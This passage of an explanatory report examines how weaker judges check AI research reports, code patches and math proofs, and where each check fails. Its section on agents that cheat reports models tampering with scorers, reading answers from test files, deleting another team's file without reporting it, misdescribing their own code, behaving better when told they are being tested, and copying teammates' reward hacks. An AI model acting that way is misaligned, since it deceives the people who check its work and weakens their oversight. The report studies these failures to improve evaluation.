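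Thorough checking is expensive. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, or about $139 for a report with 120 claims. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to $0.21 each but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. Almost all of this loss is on unsupported claims, where the share that the checker catches drops from about 76% to about 56%, though Huang and colleagues call the overall loss minor. *CompareDR* (2026) limits the cost by letting its judge request one narrow web check per criterion, and only if the result could change the score.

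A judge that searches for a claim in the claim's own words may mostly find pages that repeat it. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, avoid this by searching with the question alone, before the judge sees the answer. On short factual answers, their system had a lower average error than the best judge with only a list of reference answers when the answer was correct (0.08 against 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1), but a higher one when it was wrong (0.07 against 0.03). The retrieved evidence mainly helped the judge recognize correct answers missing from the list.

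### Does the cited page support the claim?

If the report cites a source, the judge at least knows where to check the claim. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tells its judge to consider only whether the reference supports the claim, and to treat a "page not found" message as insufficient support. A small model can make this comparison about as well as a much larger one. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 208 human-labeled scientific claims. AttrScore, with three billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.88, and GPT-4o had 0.87.

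However, the two models use very different thresholds for calling a claim supported. AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-4o accepted 46% and rejected 92%. When Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same outputs from literature-review systems, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were unsupported. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%.

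The error rates from the labeled claims cannot be used to correct these acceptance rates. If AttrScore accepted 97% of a system's citations, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the share of supported citations at (0.97 − 0.46) / 0.44 = 116%, which is impossible. The real citations must have been easier to accept than the labeled claims, so the measured error rates do not apply to them.

Reported rates of citation support in deep research outputs vary just as much. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Support fell with more searching. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude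 Opus 4.6, while the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic.

Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. It also cites DRACO, a later benchmark on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

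The choice of checker may explain much of this spread. Onweller and colleagues used a single model judge, adjusted after they reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may count against sentences the writer never meant it to cover. Goo and colleagues warn that giving the checker only the beginning of a source can inflate the unsupported rate severalfold. In *AstaBench* (2025), a judge that has only a reference's title is instructed to count the reference as support if the title suggests that the paper is relevant, which can instead easily give false credit. A team can compare two systems' citation scores only if the same checker produced both.

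Citation errors are much more common in some kinds of claim than in others. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open research systems in which several agents pass information to each other. Agents working from one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of their sentences or excerpts. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the documents from a search made errors in 62% of its sentences, and the agent that turned these summaries into notes made errors in 71%. The agents used different models, so the number of documents doesn't explain the whole gap. The error rates are also approximate, because the automatic judge matched human labels on only 76% of sentences.

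Many of these errors are citation faults, which do not mean that the claim is false. The main agent introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not fully support, and the rest were faults in how it handled citations. A judge that labels both kinds of error "inaccurate" will mislead whoever has to fix the report.

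A claim is harder to check when the cited page is on the right topic but doesn't say what the report claims. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of mismatched citations when the wrong passages were unrelated excerpts from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labeled as unsupported, where the passages were on topic. A team that tests its judge by swapping citations at random will therefore greatly overestimate how well it catches unsupported claims.

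### Is the evidence right?

Suppose the council's report says that subsidies cut peak demand by 30% and cites a battery manufacturer's brochure that says the same. The citation passes, but the judge would have to look for independent evidence to check whether subsidies had that effect. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it. "The cited page says this" and "this is true" therefore need to be separate criteria. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, checks each claim against the wider web and separately against the cited page.

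A report can get a high support score even if the research behind it is poor. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small research agent in its best setting had support for 58% of its cited claims but found only 40% of the papers it should have cited. Even the supported claims could rest on the wrong papers.

Deciding whether a source is right is probably the hardest check for a weaker judge, because the judge may trust the source for the same reasons the writer did. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research systems access to documents that looked credible but argued for a false conclusion. The systems never adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but adopted it in 54.7% of reports on average when given just one. Documents in the style of a research paper were more persuasive than social media posts (61.0% against 37.5%).

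Zhu and colleagues then had another agent check the finished reports claim by claim, using the same model and the same search results. In one of the systems, this lowered the adoption rate from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checker could find the same false document again and accept it as confirmation. Yet Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with search all recognized as false when asked about them directly. A judge may therefore miss a bad source during an ordinary check of the report, even if it could recognize the source as false when asked directly.

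A judge can easily tell whether a report endorses a false conclusion once someone has named that conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports in this task. The judge only has to check whether the endorsement is present, so it doesn't have to know that the conclusion is false.

### How accurate are specialists?

Researchers usually take gold labels from experts, but experts can be surprisingly bad at checking research reports. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the field they were checking. The students wrote the research questions and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The sentences they checked included 143 with known answers. The researchers had planted an error in 120 of these, such as a misattributed citation, reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier, and had confirmed that the other 23 were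 true.

Working without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 sentences correctly. Marking every sentence as unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the sentences were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were on the 120 planted errors. They knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers. In the first review round, a correct checker led them to fix 22.4% of the labels, and a wrong one misled them on only 2.8%. They never found the right answer on the 11.2% of sentences where both the specialist and the checker had been wrong.

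The exact figures are uncertain, partly because fifteen reports at three per specialist suggest that only about five people took part. No group reviewed the sentences again without an AI checker, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. But it is clear enough that the specialists' first labels were unreliable. A perfect judge would have agreed with them on only 60.8% of these sentences, and a team that trusted those labels would have rejected that judge.

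Labels in older fact-checking collections also contain errors. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels in one of them, Factcheck-Bench, and Huang and colleagues thought 32 of those disagreements probably reflected problems with the labels. For example, the statement that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy was labeled false. DeepFact-Eval is their own system, though, and they reviewed only its disagreements, so they would have missed any errors in the labels it agreed with.

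Gold labels for factual claims should come with the evidence behind them, so that someone else can challenge the labels. A few minutes of a specialist's time per claim is not enough, since a single hard claim can take hours to check. Planting errors in a text avoids this work, because whoever plants them already knows which claims are false.

### A report with 120 claims

A judge that does well on single claims can still be unable to say whether a long report contains a false one. Suppose a report makes 120 claims, 6 of them false. The judge catches each false claim with probability 0.8 and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one false claim gets through is

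1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

The judge also wrongly flags about 0.05 · 114 = 5.7 true claims. On average it flags between ten and eleven claims in total, and slightly fewer than half of them are false.

The table repeats the calculation with the error rates from *DeepFact*. Huang and colleagues report each checker's accuracy, precision and recall, which together give the approximate share of unsupported claims it caught.

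| Checker | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Caught, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 114 | Chance that a false claim gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the example | 80% | 5% | 4.8 | 5.7 | 74% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 80% | 8% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 74% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 76% | 12% | 4.6 | 13.5 | 81% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 56% | 11% | 3.4 | 12.5 | 97% |
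| DeepFact-Eval, Qwen-3-32B | 66% | 23% | 4.0 | 26.7 | 92% |
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 80% | 59% | 4.8 | 67.7 | 74% |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 22% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.3 | Over 99% |

The example judge is slightly better than the best checker in the table. SAFE catches as many false claims, but a reader would have to check about 72 flags to find fewer than five false claims. These rates are only a rough guide to other reports, because about half of the unsupported sentences in the test had planted errors and "unsupported" includes sentences that the evidence could not settle.

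Errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. If all six false claims came from the same bad source, the judge might catch all of them or none, and the chance of missing any would be only 20%, although the expected number of missed claims would still be 1.2.

A judge can apply the criterion "the report contains no false claims" by rejecting any report in which it flags a claim. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, and its errors are independent, a perfect report with 120 claims passes with probability 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. The judge rejects almost every report, good or bad, so its Youden's *J* on this criterion is close to zero, even though it is 0.75 on single claims.

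Counting the flags works much better. If the judge accepts reports with up to eight flags, it passes about 85% of perfect reports and rejects about 78% of reports with six false claims. The method depends on knowing the false alarm rate, and it would do little to detect a report with a single false claim. Checking each claim also helps with correcting a report. Only about 1% of the claims that the example judge does not flag are false, compared with 5% of claims in the whole report.

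### Claims that search may not settle

Some factual claims, such as "No other city has run a comparable pilot," remain hard to check even with good search and plenty of time. A judge can refute this claim by finding one such pilot, but finding none may only mean that it searched in the wrong places. To confirm the claim, the judge needs a record that should list every case, such as a complete register of pilots. When Zhu and colleagues audited their false conclusions, some of which asserted things that don't exist, they likewise checked each one against the authoritative record.

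Claims that something is the most recent have the same problem, and the right verdict also changes with time, as with the undated criterion that Peng and colleagues excluded. Claims without the word "latest" can go out of date too. A fact-checking collection labels as true the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but Huang and colleagues point to newer studies, with longer follow-up, that report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A judge should at least be told when the report was written, as raters are in *NewsBench*.

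Conclusions drawn from many sources are difficult to verify because even when every citation is correct, the conclusion can claim more than the sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing". In one example, a report concluded that one way of building image models looked more promising than another. A paper it cited did find that its model beat a rival in human evaluations, but also that the model lost on an automatic test.

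A yes-or-no check of each citation misses claims that overstate the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues instead have one agent search all the cited documents for support and another search them for limits and counterevidence. A judge then compares the claim with everything they found and scores the overstatement from 1 to 5. Across seven research systems, the share of main conclusions that scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially stronger than the evidence, ranged from about 23% to 93%. The scores are only moderately reliable. Two people agreed on the score for 58% of 73 claims, and one of them confirmed the overstatement in only 62% of the claims the judge had scored 3 or more.

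The models that wrote the text may not have read the evidence either. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search excerpts for the rest. When both models received the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence, the share of smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet.

Search also can't settle claims based on unpublished results. The effect measured in the council's pilot appears nowhere on the web, so a judge that rejects whatever it can't find will reject the report's most original finding. To check that finding, the judge needs the pilot data. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, even checkers that read whole papers can only compare a claim with existing work. They can't run a new experiment when existing studies conflict or don't cover the claim.

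No judge can yet check whether a forecast such as "subsidies will cut peak demand by a tenth by 2035" is true, so Huang and colleagues told their specialists to avoid questions about the future. But a judge can check whether a cited agency made the forecast, whether its starting figures are correct, and whether the report gives the forecast's date and assumptions.

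## Code correctness

Code is the usual example of work that is easy to check, because a weaker judge can run a program and compare its result with the right one without understanding the program. But a run only shows what the program did with one input. Suppose the council checks the script in its report's appendix by running it on the pilot data and comparing the output with the report's main estimate. A script that only prints that estimate would pass. Running it again without half of the homes would expose the trick, but only if someone thinks of that test.

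### Tests as judges

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs tests that failed before the fix, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass.

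Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can miss faults in someone else's. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed along with the fix. A patch can therefore break another part of the program and still count as correct.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in the tests for Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts every password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches passed without the conversion, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

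Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps throughout the benchmark, in four steps:

1. A model writes extra tests from the problem description and the developers' fix, and loosens any that demand one particular solution.
2. A program traces which lines of code the fix affects, and the model writes tests for the lines that no test has run.
3. A model writes plausible but wrong patches, and three models vote on whether each one really is wrong.
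4. Where a wrong patch still passes, the model writes a test that it fails. Where a correct alternative fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The method strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The method also strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

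The true share of wrong patches could be higher or lower than 19.8%. The new tests can still miss faults, and they may also reject correct patches because models wrote them and voted on what counts as wrong. Even the Django case is debatable. Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so the 25 patches arguably did what the description asked. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict in this way because developers wrote them to validate one specific change.

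### Judging code by reading it

Reading code takes fewer resources than running it and doesn't require setting up a safe place to run it. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 model judges can judge code by reading it. Each judge saw two answers to a programming-competition problem, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. In some cases the answers were programs, and in others they were test cases, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give. The table shows the accuracy of four of the judges in percent. Guessing would give 50.

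| Judge | Programs, easy | Programs, hard | Programs, all | Test cases, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6 | 56.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 47.8 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 43.9 | 58.3 | 53.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 26 judges. Scores on the "hard" pairs are low partly because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair right. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering, was much better at judging programs than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason first. The gold labels came from running tests, so a judge that noticed a fault the tests had missed would be marked wrong.

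These results do not directly show how often a judge accepts wrong code, because picking the better of two programs is easier than deciding whether one program is correct. But Jiang and colleagues also had ten judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, and those scores set a limit. Suppose a team accepts every program above some cutoff. If the right and wrong programs in a pair get the same score, the team accepts both or rejects both. The judge can therefore separate them only when the right program scores higher, which gives

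*J* ≤ share of pairs in which the right program scores higher

For QwQ-32B, the best of the ten, that share was 46%, and almost all the other pairs were ties. *J*, the true positive rate minus the rate of false credit, can therefore be at most 46%, so a cutoff that accepts 90% of the correct programs must also accept at least 44% of the wrong ones. No choice of cutoff can solve the problem with these scores. A judge that gives a plain yes or no might do better, and newer models probably would.

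Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose a correct program over every wrong one among five attempts at the same problem. It succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42% when it had written them itself. Swapping the order of two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, also describes their verdicts as sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt.

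### Running the code and writing new tests

A judge that can run the code can show that it is incorrect by finding one input that produces a clearly wrong result. Anyone can then confirm the fault by rerunning that input, even if they could not have found it themselves. If the judge finds no such input, the code may still be incorrect, because the judge may have tried the wrong inputs.

The table compares the three kinds of judge on the Django patch and on code in general.

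| Judge | Does it catch the Django fault? | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original tests | No | Any fault that the tests don't trigger | A correct patch that differs from the developers' fix |
| A model that only reads the code | Only if it knows that the password must be text | Code that looks right | Correct code that it misunderstands |
| A model or person that runs the code and writes tests | Only if it tries a password that isn't text | A fault that it doesn't think of triggering | Correct code, if it expects the wrong result |

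A weaker judge that writes tests runs a serious risk of expecting the wrong result. Qwen3-8B was barely better than guessing at telling which of two test cases had the right output, so many of the tests it wrote could be wrong. Some tests avoid this problem because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, if the council doubles every home's electricity use in the data, the estimated saving in kilowatts should double too. The judge can check this without calculating the saving, and a script that prints a fixed number will fail.

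*SWE-ABS* is the best available evidence of what such a judge can add. It caught faults in about a fifth of the patches that had already passed, but it had access to the developers' fix when writing its tests. A judge with only the problem description would probably catch fewer faults and reject more correct patches.

### What maintainers accept

A project's maintainers also care whether a patch is readable and fits the rest of the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches as if they were real proposals. Five AI models had written the patches to address 95 problems, but the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them.

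The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%, so their standards were stricter than, or at least different from, those of the original reviewers. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

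METR treats the 68% as exact in its calculation, but that figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. There is clearly a gap, but its size is less certain than METR's error margins suggest. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and the models could not respond to comments as a human developer would. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models may do better.

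Some patches had faults that the tests should ideally have caught, such as not solving the problem or breaking other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the share of patches that maintainers accepted, but more of its rejected patches had only quality problems, which is progress that the acceptance rate alone doesn't show.

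The gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may be wider for larger changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the 15 attempts they reviewed ready to merge. This was a small test of one model, and the staff did not maintain those projects.

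### Criteria that need more than the code

The table sorts the other criteria that code rubrics often contain. A judge could not verify some of them even by reading the final code perfectly.

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Is it visible in the final code? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The code, its settings and the libraries it uses, plus attempts to attack it | Partly |
| Maintainability | The code, the rest of the project and its conventions | Yes, to someone who knows the project |
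| Performance at scale | Timed runs on realistic amounts of data | Partly |
| Fit with what the user wanted | The request, any later messages and sometimes the user's reaction | Only in comparison with the request |
| Obeying project rules on the way | The record of commands, edits and messages | Often not |

Judging security means checking that flaws are absent, which is easier when the rubric names specific ones, such as a password written into the code. An open question like "is this secure?" requires the judge to work out how an attacker might exploit the code. A test can show that a particular attack fails, but it can't rule out every other attack.

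A slow method can look reasonable and pass every test on a small file. Suppose the council's script compares every pair of homes. With *n* homes, it makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 720,000 for the 1,200 homes in the pilot. If that takes one second, the same script would take almost three hours for a city of 120,000 homes. A judge can catch this without spotting the slow step if it can time the script on a large invented dataset.

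To assess fit, the judge has to know what the user meant. If the council wanted a script that its own analysts could rerun every year, a script that accepts only the pilot's exact file would satisfy the written request but be useless to the council. The judge can't learn what the council wanted from the code or from tests based on the same incomplete request. Asking the user is often the quickest way to find out.

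A judge can check a project rule about the code itself, such as "use no outside libraries", by reading the final version. Breaking a rule about how the work is done, such as "do not upload household data", may leave no evidence there. Two agents can submit identical scripts even though one of them sent the residents' data to an outside service. To check this kind of rule, the judge has to search the whole record of the agent's work, and on RuVerBench most judges were less accurate on coding records than on reports.

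### Agents that cheat to pass

An agent can also pass a check by defeating its purpose. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

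Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. A check of the free space would have passed. The cheating rates have wide margins of error, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

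Cheating can account for a large part of a benchmark score even when the check is exact. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that require the agent to obtain a hidden piece of text. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Under the strictest of three prompts, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

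Kouremetis cites earlier audits of similar tasks that found far less cheating, one in 0.3% of records and another in 3.4% of successful ones. The models and methods differed, so part of the gap may be real, but an audit can also miss cases. The 0.3% figure came from NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI center built a tool to search its old records for cheating. People confirmed each case the center reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

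An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative set of experiments, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. A judge that reads only the final summary could not notice this mismatch.

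The same experiments give a reason to doubt published cheating rates. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If a model recognizes a test without being told, its measured rate could be lower than its rate in real work. This result comes from only one environment and doesn't show that any model recognized Gray Swan's tests.

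DebugML, the research group behind a search tool called Meerkat, points out that a judge that reads one record at a time will miss failures that are visible only across many. For example, a cheating shortcut that looks like luck in one run is suspicious when it appears in fifty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes verdicts on the planted shortcuts reliable without a judge, though an agent may still find others.

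When agents share their work, a judge may also catch a cheat too late to stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. A team that shows agents one another's submissions should therefore remove rejected cheats, not just label them.

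METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real cases outside benchmarks in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The list can't show how common such behavior is, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and reported.

### Human review when output doubles

Many teams rely on human review to catch what tests miss, but reviewers have limited time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

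The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Its total number of pull requests had by then grown to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
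| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. An approval without a comment can follow a careful reading, but it leaves no evidence of one. He and colleagues also found signs of attention. Changes labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

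Other projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the work than on AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

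At the company that He and colleagues studied, the revert rate (the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change) fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden wave of obviously broken code, because developers usually notice a change that stops the product from working and undo it quickly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks, though He and colleagues could not check whether the fixes concerned the same code.

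But the revert rate counts only faults that someone notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults traced × share of those undone

Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, developers trace half of those faults, and they revert half of the changes that caused them. The revert rate is 1%. Now suppose the share of changes with a fault doubles to 8%, but developers have less time and trace only a quarter of the faults. The revert rate is still 1%, while the share of changes with an undiscovered fault has risen from 2% to 6%. If the number of changes also grows from 1,000 to 3,100, the number of undiscovered faults rises from 20 to 186.

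These figures are invented, and they also fit a more favorable explanation, that the automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as the human comments they replaced. The revert rate can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it is a poor measure of security flaws that no one has exploited yet or code that will be hard to change in two years. He and his colleagues accept that their measures miss such problems. To find out, the company could pick merged changes at random and have experienced engineers examine them thoroughly, including changes no one has complained about.

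## Validity of reasoning and proofs

A judge can't run an ordinary written argument the way it runs a script, so it has to follow the argument itself. Evaluators often replace this difficult check with an easier one. There are really three criteria here, and they need different evidence:

- The final answer is right.
- Each step follows from what came before.
- The reasoning as a whole supports the stated conclusion.

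Suppose a test asks which prime numbers are one less than a square number. The only one is 3, and each of these solutions finds it:

- *Factoring.* n² − 1 equals (n − 1)(n + 1). When n is greater than 2, both factors are greater than 1, so the product isn't prime. That leaves n = 1, which gives 0, and n = 2, which gives 3.
- *Odd and even.* If n is odd, n² − 1 is an even number other than 2, so it isn't prime. If n is even, n² − 1 is a multiple of 3, so it is prime only when it equals 3.
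- *Examples.* 4 − 1 = 3 is prime, but 9 − 1 = 8, 16 − 1 = 15 and 25 − 1 = 24 are not. So 3 is the only one.

Only the factoring solution is a proof. The odd-and-even solution relies on a false step, because 36 − 1 = 35 is not a multiple of 3. The examples solution gets every calculation right, but checking four squares doesn't prove the claim for all of them. The answer key contains only the number 3, so all three solutions pass when graded against it.

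"So 3 is the only one" is also a step, and a perfect check of every step would catch it. But a real judge may confirm the four calculations and not notice that they don't support this conclusion. False steps can be just as hard to see in long proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong claim, the rest of a proof can follow correctly from it, without any visible sign of the error.

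### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often solutions with the right final answer contain a wrong step. It used 3,400 solutions by 12 open models, half with the right final answer and half without. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. Among the solutions with the right answer, wrong steps appeared in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% (259 of 500) of those to Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. A judge who checked only final answers would have accepted all 500. The models date from 2024, and current ones may reach right answers with wrong steps much less often.

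The experts marked only the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly finds that x = 2 and then doubles it to get 4, people can disagree about whether the doubling step is correct. Even the first error was hard to find. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts, out of up to five per solution, agreed.

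The judges then had to name the same step or say there was no error. Their score was the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, which is low if either accuracy is low. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9 and Llama-3.1-8B 5.1. GPT-4o scored 79.2 on grade-school problems but 53.5 on Omni-MATH.

A good score on ProcessBench turned out to be a poor predictor of performance on harder proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set the same task with newer problems and solutions written by stronger models. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 on this version. It accepted about 98% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

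### Weaker judges accept almost every step

Hard2Verify uses solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads. Experts labeled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, which took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. They judged 58% of the steps correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges, and GPT-5 did best at labeling individual steps, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. They report each judge's balanced accuracy *m* and the harmonic mean *h* of its true positive and true negative rates. Both rates can be recovered from these, since they equal

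*m* ± √(*m*(*m* − *h*))

The larger one is the true positive rate for the judges in the table, which tend to accept too much.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted (false credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 81.1% | 95% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 95% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.2% | 93% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97% | 56% |
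| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 98% | 90% |

These judges fail more by accepting bad steps than by rejecting good ones, and the weakest accept almost everything. The labels somewhat overstate the first problem because the experts counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. A judge that misses one early error can therefore be marked wrong on every step built on it.

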